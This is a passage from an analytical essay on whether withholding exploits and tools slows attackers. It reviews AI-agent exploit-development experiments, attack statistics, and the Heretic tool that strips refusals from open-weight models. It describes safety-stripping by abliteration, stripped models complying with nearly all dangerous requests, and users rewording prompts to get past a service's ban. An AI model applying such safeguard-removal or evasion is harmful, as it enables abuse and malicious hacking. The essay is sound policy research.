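The cost of an exploit in these experiments ranges from $1 to about $2,000, partly because the researchers defined success differently. The table also includes *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026), which gave AI agents only the compiled old and patched versions of real software, without the source code or any description of the flaw.

| Experiment | Target | What counted as success | Successes | Cost |
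|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| valmarelox | Packages in small test applications | Attack works only on the old version | 10 (attempts unknown) | About $1 per flaw |
| Ullah and colleagues | Open-source projects | Flaw reproduced and checked | 428 of 841 | $2.77 per flaw |
| Pu and colleagues | Linux kernel | Crash | 56 of 100 | $4 per flaw |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Compiled programs | Secret file read | 20 of 100 | $28 per flaw |
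| Ament and colleagues | Complete Firefox browser | Visitor's file stolen | 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 per version, after setup |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Full control of the machine | 8 of 21 | About $2,000 per exploit |

A crash proves that an attacker can reach and trigger the flaw. To take control, the attacker must then turn the resulting error into a way to read or change particular parts of the computer's memory, and get past defenses designed to prevent this. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the 100 flaws but exploited only 20, at about $141 per exploit. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, and Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none.

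The team rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, switching on several common defenses, and Codex then exploited only two of them. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because Codex often failed on a second attempt at a flaw it had exploited before. Still, the defenses clearly blocked some attacks, including one that had worked in the main test.

Escaping a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can't easily go further, is harder still. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. All the models could trigger flaws, but only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the engine's sandbox. It took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model took full control in the standard setup.

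Exploits for hardened targets also take much more computing, because the model has to try many approaches and work out why each one failed. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 flaws, first with its reasoning turned off and then with it set to maximum. The average cost per flaw rose from $2.33 to $31.42, and the number of exploits from none to five. I therefore think the $1 and $2,000 figures measure different tasks, since $1 is the cost of attacking an undefended package and $2,000 is the cost of taking control of Windows.

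### What withholding an exploit still achieves

Two of the experiments help to distinguish between what attackers learn from a patch and what a published exploit would add. Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex 20 flaws with and without the patched program. It exploited five with the patched program and two without it. They also read the records of all 26 successful attacks by the different agents and found that 17 directly used what the patch had changed.

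Ullah and colleagues came closer to testing disclosure by friction. They took 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE could reliably reproduce and withheld different pieces of information.

| Information available | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---:|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| No advisory or proof of concept | 11 of 15 |
| No patch | 10 of 15 |
| Short description only | 9 of 15 |

Withholding the proof of concept stopped the system on four flaws, but these were easy flaws, and the system had three tries at each. In one case that the team followed closely, the system took nine minutes and $0.67 without the advisory, and 20 minutes and $4.50 with only a one-sentence description.

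The larger test points the same way. Adding up the paper's figures for the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 56% of those with a published proof of concept and 43% of those without. The flaws in the two groups differ, so the missing code may not explain the whole gap. (The paper also states that 231 of the 428 successes had no public proof of concept. That is hard to reconcile with the breakdown, since it would mean that having one made success less likely overall.)

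Some developers withhold the explanation of a fix as well as the exploit. When Pu and colleagues removed the note that Linux developers attach to each change, their system's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. This effect may not last. In Wijayadi and colleagues' more recent test, giving Codex a description of the flaw didn't raise its success rate. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents, given only a rough idea of what a flaw involved, found it before the public patch came out.

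Withholding a finished exploit for a hardened target is more worthwhile. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so a researcher who withheld a working exploit for one of those would be withholding something the best model tested couldn't reproduce within its budget. But attackers seldom need a particular flaw. Someone who wants control of a Windows machine can use any of the eight flaws that Mythos Preview did exploit, and withholding an exploit for a ninth doesn't protect a computer that has none of the patches installed.

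Even when AI can exploit a flaw, a cost of $1,000 or $2,000 would deter casual misusers until someone publishes an exploit, but not a criminal group that expects to earn far more than that from a single company.

Withholding the fix itself until users can install it may be the most useful delay. Ament and colleagues recommend this to open-source projects, along with faster releases. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, although a week is still longer than GLM 5.3 took. Closed-source companies already release the fix and the update together, but their customers often take time to install it because they have to test patches first or can't interrupt service.

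Medical devices and industrial control systems can take far longer to patch, since many accept updates only during fixed maintenance periods. One exploit writer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues waits a few months after a patch before publishing an exploit. Nearly every copy of Firefox will have updated itself by then, but some of these devices and control systems will still be running the old software.

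## Attack records before and after exploit code is published

Attack records show what attackers did to real organizations, while experiments with AI models show what an attacker could build from a patch. But nobody chose at random which exploits to publish, so flaws with public exploit code may differ from the rest in other ways.

### How often exploit code appears

Most software flaws never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, checked 75,807 flaws from a six-year period against two common collections of exploit code and found public exploits for 3,164. Half of those exploits were published within two days, but the mean delay was 91 days because some took much longer.

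Many of the quick exploits behind the two-day median may have come from the person who found the flaw and published everything at once, so the median doesn't show how quickly other people rebuild withheld exploits. The flaws without public code also include some for which nobody wrote an exploit and some whose finders kept one private.

Other researchers have counted more public exploits, partly because they used broader definitions and more sources. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, searched 13 platforms and included bug reports that explain how to trigger a flaw.

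| Study | Flaws examined | Share with public code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 | 4.1% within a year |
| Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security | 59,695 | 6.5% |
| Dang and colleagues | 234,982 | 21.1% |

People often copy exploit code once it is public. In *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (2026), Robin The found more than 93,000 exploit projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for 6,531 flaws. Most were copies, and a small group of users produced much of the original work. Persuading those users to delay publication might reduce the supply of new exploits, but it couldn't remove copies already made.

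### Attacks on flaws with public code

Kenna Security sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first. It commissioned the research firm Cyentia to analyze data from nearly 500 organizations, along with attacks detected by Fortinet's firewalls and other security devices. The table divides the flaws by whether exploit code was public and whether anyone had detected an attack.

| | Attacks detected | No attacks detected |
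|---|---:|---:|
| Public exploit code | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| No public exploit code | 2.4% | 91.1% |

Attackers used 20% of the flaws with public exploit code and less than 3% of the others. But about two-thirds of the flaws they used had no public exploit code.

The difference in the number of attacks was much larger. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and six times as many organizations detected attacks on them. These figures imply that roughly nine-tenths of all recorded activity involved flaws with public code.

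Some attacks need no exploit code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker may only have to type database commands into a website form. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security therefore repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and the gap grew to nearly 30 times.

At least part of the gap probably exists because the same flaws attract both researchers and attackers, so withholding exploits may not prevent most attacks. A flaw that gives easy control of a popular product can bring a researcher recognition and a criminal money. It would probably attract more attacks than an obscure flaw even if every researcher withheld the code. Comparing only flaws that allow remote control is fairer, but it doesn't adjust for how popular the product is or how easy the flaw is to use.

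There is good evidence that researchers prefer such flaws. Dang and colleagues found public exploit code for 13.9% of flaws rated critical and 4.1% of those rated low. The share was 43.8% for code-injection flaws, which tend to be easy to exploit, but only 10.3% for a type of memory flaw that often does little damage by itself.

Two other problems could inflate the gap. Researchers sometimes write an exploit because attacks have already made a flaw newsworthy, so the attacks led to the code. Security devices also detect many attacks by their signatures, patterns typical of a known attack. Public exploit code makes signatures easier to write, so the records may miss more of the attacks on flaws that have no public code.

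The security company Mandiant found a weaker connection among flaws disclosed in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, Mandiant's analysts saw no consistent relationship between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. They knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws with public exploit code.

Two of Mandiant's cases suggest why the relationship varies. Attackers quickly used a published exploit for WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, because the flaw was simple enough for automated attacks. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software also had public exploits and wide attention, but attacks took much longer to appear. Attackers still had to get past several memory protections and handle a complicated custom encoding. Withholding an exploit probably matters more when publishing it would leave attackers little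 else to do.

### Code published before the patch

Cyentia also compared exploits published before a patch with those published afterwards. When the code came first, attacks occurred an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch. In the previous volume of the series, the difference was 47 days. The difference grows the longer researchers track the flaws, so neither figure is a constant.

Cyentia found that organizations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code was published before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Some researchers argue that early publication helps defenders by making people fix flaws sooner, and this result counts against that argument. Cyentia also tested a second version of the argument.

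The second is that attacks only seem to start earlier because public code helps defenders detect them. If so, new signatures should immediately reveal many attacks that were already under way. For 17% of flaws, the first detected attack did come on the day the signature was released, but activity on the day of release made up less than 0.2% of the recorded total. Signatures also tended to appear sooner when the patch came first. Cyentia concluded that publishing code early helps attackers more than defenders.

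These tests don't rule out late patches as an explanation for part of the 98 days. Cyentia timed attacks from the patch's release, so a late patch makes attacks look early. If attacks always start 30 days after a flaw becomes public, they start 30 days after a patch released that same day, but 30 days before a patch released 60 days later. Code is more likely to precede a patch when the patch is late, so late patches probably explain some of the difference. A researcher therefore can't assume that waiting for a patch before publishing code would delay attacks by 98 days.

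Cyentia recommended withholding exploits for some time after the patch as well, because many organizations install patches slowly. They took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and the business software maker SAP. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, had recently added 30 days for people to patch before it published full details. That is long enough to protect about half of the affected Google and Microsoft systems, but far fewer of those running SAP.

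### Immediate and limited disclosure

Comparing ways of disclosing a flaw avoids some of these problems. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used security alerts to compare flaws disclosed immediately to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, which gave companies time to prepare. They reported in a blog post that attacks came earlier after immediate disclosure, but that their total number did not change.

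Ransbotham and Mitra also report that attacks spread faster after immediate disclosure and reached more of the potential targets. The effect was stronger when many flaws were being reported at once. They suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If that is still true, the recent surge in reported flaws could make limited disclosure more valuable.

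This comparison handles the problem of attractive flaws better than Cyentia's does. How someone discloses a flaw depends partly on their principles and their dealings with the company, not just on how useful the flaw is to criminals. If the flaws that went straight to the public had been much more attractive to criminals, they should also have drawn more attacks in total, but the totals were about the same.

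The comparison is imperfect. A researcher may go public because a company ignored a private report, and that company may also be slow to patch. Immediate disclosure also changes several things at once, including the date, the amount of detail and sometimes the availability of code. The study therefore measures the effect of an overall disclosure policy and can't isolate the effect of withholding an exploit.

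Limited disclosure may have done more than delay attacks, even though the total was unchanged. Immediate disclosure spread about the same number of attempts across more targets, so limited disclosure may have spared some firms altogether. This matters because security alerts mostly record attempts, and a tenth attempt against one firm probably does less harm than a first attempt against another.

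The unchanged total is consistent with Cyentia's 15-fold gap. Details of a flaw can still come out after a period of limited disclosure, and attackers can then use them, but Cyentia's comparison group consisted of flaws with no known public code.

### Attackers who avoid work

Evidence about how attackers choose their tools gives the strongest support for disclosure by friction. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams) treats a criminal who attacks large numbers of computers as someone running a business. An exploit works on fewer machines as people install patches and update their antivirus software, but the criminal keeps using it until a new one would bring in enough extra money to justify the work of building it.

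The model predicts that such attackers will prefer easy flaws, often use only one flaw in each version of a program, and be slow to add new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions with Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, looking at cases in which the same software on the same computer was attacked twice. The second attack was more likely to reuse the original flaw than to exploit a new one unless more than two years had passed. New flaws took three to four years to replace the old ones completely.

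An example with invented numbers shows how this helps the case for withholding exploits. Suppose a criminal earns $1 from each infected computer. An old exploit still works on 20,000 computers, and a new one would work on 24,000, so switching is worth $4,000. If building the new exploit costs $10,000, the criminal will stick with the old one. But if a researcher publishes a finished exploit that costs only $500 to adapt, the criminal will switch and infect 4,000 more computers.

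Now suppose that an AI system can build the same exploit for $1,000. The criminal will switch whether or not the researcher publishes, so withholding no longer protects the extra 4,000 computers. It never protected the other 20,000, which were already vulnerable to the old exploit. Although attackers are reluctant to do extra work, withholding details deters them only while rebuilding the exploit costs more than they expect to gain.

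The model fits mass attackers better than others. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that criminals who target chip-and-PIN cards update their methods quickly. Criminals also rent exploits to each other, so one seller can pay to build an exploit and spread the cost over many customers. Symantec's records predate AI systems that can build some exploits for a few dollars.

More recent figures still suggest that attackers don't use every flaw they could. VulnCheck, which tracks exploits and attacks, reports in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number with newly reported attacks rose by only 10%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods. These attack figures may rise, since evidence of an attack often surfaces much later.

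### Published exploits often need repairs

Attackers still have work to do after an exploit is published. Dang and colleagues collected 470,921 public reports containing exploit code or instructions for triggering a flaw, and found that the reports lacked about 30% of the important details on average. Only 58% included the steps needed to trigger the flaw, and fewer than 1% explained how to tell whether the attempt had worked.

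The team then asked security researchers with more than three years of experience to reproduce 150 flaws from the published reports. They reproduced only 42 without outside help. After they filled in missing details and fixed errors, the total rose to 118.

| Type of report | Flaws | Worked directly | Worked after repairs | Failed | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code to run | 83 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 3 hours |
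| Steps to carry out by hand | 67 | 8 | 31 | 28 | 5.5 hours |

The times exclude setting up the vulnerable software, so the full job took longer. A beginner might have needed much more time or given up. Using a published exploit can therefore still take some work, though a report with working code leaves less to do than one that only lists the steps.

AI was already making it easier to reproduce flaws. Of the 76 flaws that the researchers reproduced after repairs, they credited 49 to help from language models such as GPT-4o, which filled in missing details, diagnosed errors or rewrote old code. They reproduced the other 27 by combining reports from different websites, since a detail left out of one report may appear in another.

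Most of the failures would matter less to an attacker. In 22 of the 32 cases, the researchers couldn't set up the vulnerable software, often because it was proprietary or the old version was no longer available. An attacker's target is already running the software, although the attacker may still want a copy for testing. Missing information in the reports accounted for only eight failures.

Cyentia counted both rough demonstrations and finished exploits as public code, so its 15-fold gap can't show how much difference a finished exploit makes. Counts of public exploits are probably also becoming less informative. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025 and linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work.

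### Attacks that begin before disclosure

Withholding an exploit can't prevent attacks by people who already have one. Attackers who use a zero-day, a flaw with no patch available yet, found it themselves or bought an exploit from someone who had.

VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. The table shows how long each flaw had been in the public catalog when attacks on it came to light.

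| Time after publication | Flaws | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| On or before the same day | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

The share in the first row was about 24% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Not all of these flaws were zero-days. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some companies had issued a public warning before the catalog entry appeared, and attackers exploited the flaws between the two. In those cases, withholding details from the warning could still have made a difference.

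Withholding exploit code could have delayed the first attack on at most the other 77% of flaws. The real share is smaller, because some of those attackers would have built their own exploit from the patch or already had one that nobody had noticed. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack also fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which leaves less time for withholding to help.

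Mandiant's figures look more alarming. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at about −7 days, or a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can be negative even when most attacks start after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 59 days before its patch and four others six days after theirs, the mean is −7 days. VulnCheck's median is less sensitive to extreme cases, and it counts from the catalog entry instead of the patch. The two companies also track different sets of attacks, so a median of 80 days and a mean of −7 days can both be right.

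Even for a zero-day, withholding the exploit may limit how many other attackers join in. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards. Withholding the exploit could not have stopped the first two groups, which already had one. The later groups might have needed a published exploit, or they might have worked from the patches or obtained the code privately.

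Some criminals don't depend on published code. VulnCheck found that 56% of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 first became known because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. In January 2026, about a third of the flaws used in these attacks still had no public or commercial exploit. However, the lack of public code may have kept less capable attackers from using those flaws.

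Many intrusions don't involve a software flaw. Exploits were the most common way into systems in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32%. Another 11% began with phone calls that tricked people into giving attackers access, which withholding exploit code does nothing to prevent.

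## Safety-stripped models before and after a one-command tool

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that removes a model's refusals with a single command, in November 2025. Abliteration, the technique it uses, had been public for a year and a half by then, along with code, tutorials and finished models. Heretic revealed no secret but removed most of the remaining work, so its release was a natural experiment in whether that work had been holding people back. If it had, many more people should have started making safety-stripped models after the release.

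### What the tool changed

Before Heretic, people who wanted to strip a model of its safeguards had to understand its inner workings and adapt a Python program to it, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. Weidmann publishes Heretic under the username p-e-w. According to the project's page, p-e-w's *Heretic*, anyone who can run a command-line program can use the tool, and stripping an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 45 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

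Heretic also seems to remove refusals at least as well as a specialist. Weidmann compared three stripped versions of a Google model that originally refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts. Each version refused only three. Heretic's version changed the model's behavior on harmless prompts the least, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no change, while the two versions made by other people scored 0.45 and 1.04. This was the developer's own test of one model. But *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the security company Alice used Heretic on six models, which then complied with 96% to 100% of 110 dangerous requests. A model can comply with a request and still give a wrong answer, and correctness is harder to test.

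### How 10a Labs counted models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. That gave 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them into 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets, and rejected the rest. Nobody checked a sample of its labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

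The study covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and dates each model by when it appeared on Hugging Face. Some of the table's figures are calculated from 10a Labs' data. The table applies Heretic's 54% share of new models in early 2026 to the whole period after the tool's release, which is reasonable because the share in November was 55.5%. 10a Labs' producer counts, about 640 before and 1,055 after, appear to be running totals, so the table converts them into new producers per month.

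| Monthly average | 22 months before Heretic | About 4.5 months after |
|---|---:|---:|
| New original stripped models | 89 | 338 |
| Made with Heretic | 0 | about 183 |
| Made in other or unknown ways | 89 | about 155 |
| People publishing their first one | about 29 | about 92 |

Part of the increase may come from the way 10a Labs counted. The count leaves out models that their makers or Hugging Face deleted before the search, and older models had more time to be deleted. Models made with Heretic often have "Heretic" in their names, which probably makes them easier to find. Heretic also offers to upload each finished model, so some people may now publish models they would once have kept on their own computers.

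### How much of the rise Heretic explains

Production by other methods also rose, from 89 models a month to about 155. Heretic's 183 models a month equal about 73% of the total increase of 249, but the tool caused that full share only if nobody would have made any of those models without it. Some of its users had surely stripped models before. If half of the Heretic models replaced ones people would have made anyway, the tool caused about 37% of the increase.

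Heretic's actual share could be higher than its labeled share, since some of the models with no named tool were probably made with it. Across the whole study, 21% of the originals came with no information about how their makers had stripped them, and another 17% had descriptions that mentioned abliteration but no particular tool.

In November, people used Heretic to make 132 models, which leaves about 106 for all other methods, only slightly more than before. If Heretic's share stayed the same over the following months, the other methods averaged about 170 models a month. Either many later Heretic models weren't labeled, or something else was also encouraging people to strip models.

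One possible explanation for the increase in stripped models is the growing popularity of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading ones and found that their total downloads grew from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Downloads averaged about 21 million a month before March 2025 and 142 million a month afterwards. More good models and more people using them would probably have led to more stripped models even without a new tool.

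On the other hand, growth seems to have been slowing shortly before Heretic came out. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, noticed this in data that ended in September 2025 and suggested that fewer notable new models were coming out for people to modify. A sudden jump after a slowdown is better evidence that Heretic had an effect than a jump during a boom would be. The tool's share went from nothing in October to more than half in November.

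Heretic didn't work on every type of model at first, so researchers could use the unsupported types as a control group. If stripped versions of supported and unsupported types became more common at the same rate, the tool probably wasn't the main cause of the increase. 10a Labs doesn't report this comparison.

### More models or more people

10a Labs credits Heretic with expanding the number of producers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, but its other figures suggest a smaller role. People used Heretic to make about 820 models in 4.5 months (183 a month), and Heretic users made 4.6 models each on average. If that average covers only Heretic models, there were about 180 Heretic users, fewer than half of the roughly 415 new producers. The rest must have used another method or not named the tool.

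Heretic's users seem to have been more likely to continue after their first model. About 49% published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who retrained models. One account used Heretic to strip safeguards from models in 72 families in 79 days. Much of the effect may therefore have come from a fairly small number of people who could now make many models with little effort.

The wider public took an interest in Heretic later. Orr's chart shows that the number of people who had starred it on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it, stayed low until February 2026 and then climbed steeply to 17,800 by mid-April. 10a Labs stopped collecting data in early March, so it may have missed a second, larger wave of producers.

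All this matters less for the availability of stripped popular models than one might expect. Withholding a stripped model fails as soon as one republisher releases an equivalent, and hundreds of people were already releasing stripped models before Heretic. Anyone who wanted a stripped model in October 2025, and didn't mind which, could choose from nearly 2,000 originals. Heretic probably mattered mainly because it got new and obscure models stripped sooner and let people strip a model themselves if nobody had published the one they wanted.

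The natural experiment gives mixed support to disclosure by friction. The skill needed to use the older tools apparently kept many people from making stripped models, or from making more than one. But this offered very little protection while anyone could download the stripped models that others had made.

### Applications grew before Heretic

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out, so the tool can't have started the acceleration.

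10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a free program that downloads a model from its own online library and runs it with one command. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its place in Ollama's library. Models uploaded without being packaged for easy use seem to attract few developers.

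If that is right, even a little work deters people, and developers respond more to how easily they can run a model than to how many models exist. The only evidence is the timing, though, and AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025, which made every kind of application easier to write. 10a Labs doesn't compare these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models, so it can't show that stripped models were being used in a growing share of applications.

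### Copies and takedowns

Most of the stripped models on Hugging Face are copies. A full-size model is often too large for a home computer, so other users compress it by storing its weights less precisely, then upload the smaller version. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest made 2,905, or 36%. That account takes requests from the public and has handled about 3,000 discussions.

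Deleting an original leaves these copies online, and many are outside Hugging Face's control. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms.

One producer raised the average. Its 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged just under two. 10a Labs doesn't report how many originals had no copies. Deleting an uncopied original might make it unavailable to anyone who hadn't already saved it, but people are least likely to copy models that few want.

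Compressed copies aren't perfect replacements for the originals. Sokhansanj found that uncompressed models were the most downloaded, even though more than half of the listings used a format designed for consumer hardware. Removing a popular original could therefore inconvenience many people, at least for a while.

10a Labs argues that because so few accounts make the copies, changes affecting those accounts would have more effect than action against individual producers. One of the top three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. However, compressing a model is routine work that these accounts have partly automated, and others could take it over. Sokhansanj describes an account that made many of the most popular compressed models and then became less active. By September 2025, a different account was hosting the most.

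Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. It doesn't ban stripped models as such, and a model that merely never refuses may not fall under the prohibition. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM 5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that a month later the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM 5.3 on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other people's models marketed for hacking were also still there, so anyone looking for the deleted model could choose a different one.

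Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone was a different matter. The people who made the technique possible disagree about how worrying this is. Weidmann said that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, said he felt "a bit torn".

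### Why the totals differ

Published totals range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mainly because each count includes different things.

| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any, and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Listings that match keywords such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
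| 10a Labs, originals | March 2026 | Models that someone stripped | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, everything | March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

Lin's team had the broadest definition. They trained a program to trace how models were related, so that it could flag a model built from uncensored data even if its description didn't mention this. About 75% of the models they counted were compressed copies, and only 548 were made by abliteration. They also included ordinary models that developers had released without safeguards, such as the original Mistral 7B, so not every model in their total had been stripped.

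Sokhansanj's keywords would miss a stripped model with an uninformative name and include a role-play model that still refused some requests. In a test, 20 of the models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models, so an "uncensored" label is good but imperfect evidence that a model will comply with such prompts.

Trends are safer to judge from a single source. NPR reported that the number of abliterated models had risen from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 roughly two years later. These figures don't show how the total number of stripped models changed, because abliteration was new in 2024 and some of its growth came from replacing older methods.

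Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs' widest count peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. The two counts aren't directly comparable because one uses a broader definition than the other, and comparing them anyway would make Heretic's effect look negligible. Lin's series does show that the number of new models was already growing rapidly before Heretic.

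### Downloads and users

The increase in stripped models would matter little if nobody used them. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 listings, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary model, alone had 38.4 million at the time. Five accounts served 61% of the downloads, so most of the stripped models had a small audience.

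The average that Lin and colleagues reported, 15,461 downloads per model, is a poor guide to how many people use a typical stripped model. It implies about 179 million downloads in total, but their ten most popular models account for about 85 million of these, or 47%, and several of those ten are ordinary models like Mistral 7B. Fewer than 8% of all the models they identified had more than 10,000 downloads.

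Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests and bots. A rented computer that starts afresh each morning may download the same model every day. The counts can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

Some companies offer safety-stripped models to their customers. Lin and colleagues examined Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, and found that it had renamed two Dolphin models to hide their origin. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai had paid Dolphin's creator to make a stripped model for it and was also selling access to a model stripped with Heretic. Download counts don't include these companies' customers.

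### Malicious applications

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the other 75% ambiguous and apparently classed none as harmless, although 16% of all the applications were document-processing tools and 37% were general chatbots.

An AI classifier made these decisions, again without a human check. If it wrongly flagged one in ten of the applications that weren't malicious, up to about 137 of the 411 could be mistakes. The classifier could also have missed malicious applications whose descriptions sounded innocent.

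Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals spent seven days manually reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, about 6%, to be malicious. The 14 were role-play and storytelling tools for explicit or offensive content, including HitlerGPT, a chatbot that imitates Hitler and produces hateful text. The reviewers thought most of the others had benign purposes. The two studies used different search methods and definitions of malicious, and were done at different times, so the true share could have risen between them. But the gap is too wide to treat 25% as a measurement of criminal use.

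Few of the applications seem to have a large following. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven, and 109 of them together had more than a third of the total. One user had published a hacking chatbot and a malware generator built on a Dolphin model. The first had 201 stars and the second 25. Stars don't show how many people ran the software or whether it worked.

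Model makers mostly advertise sexual or general purposes. In Lin and colleagues' data, makers advertised 3,446 models for erotic or similar role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for help with offensive hacking. But people can use a model for things its maker never mentioned, and a general model that never refuses will also answer questions about hacking.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns sexual content. Muah.AI reportedly hosted role-play prompts that involved child sexual abuse. The company banned these prompts and had begun removing them, but Lin and colleagues found users rewording prompts to get around the ban. Muah.AI's paid plans cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and at least 183 users said they had paid.

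Criminals also discuss these models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings among the 16,106 they collected. About 20 advertised applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a cheap substitute for commercial criminal chatbots. The number is small, but the search relied on the names of known models and would have missed private conversations and sellers who didn't name their model.

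The sellers of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot advertised on the forums, said it ran on GPT-J-6B. GPT-J-6B is one of the earliest open models, and its developers never trained it to refuse requests. Withholding every safety-stripped model would therefore not have stopped WormGPT, although a criminal who wants a modern, more capable model will usually need a stripped one.

NPR describes two more cases. According to the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get past an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. NPR does not report that an attack or a scam followed in either case.

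In late 2026, researchers were still treating a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a future event. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine predictions about how the first one might happen. Smaller crimes are harder to rule out because a stripped model can run on a laptop with no internet connection and, unlike a hosted chatbot, leaves no records with a company. Investigators may learn that one was used only if they seize the computer or the offender talks.

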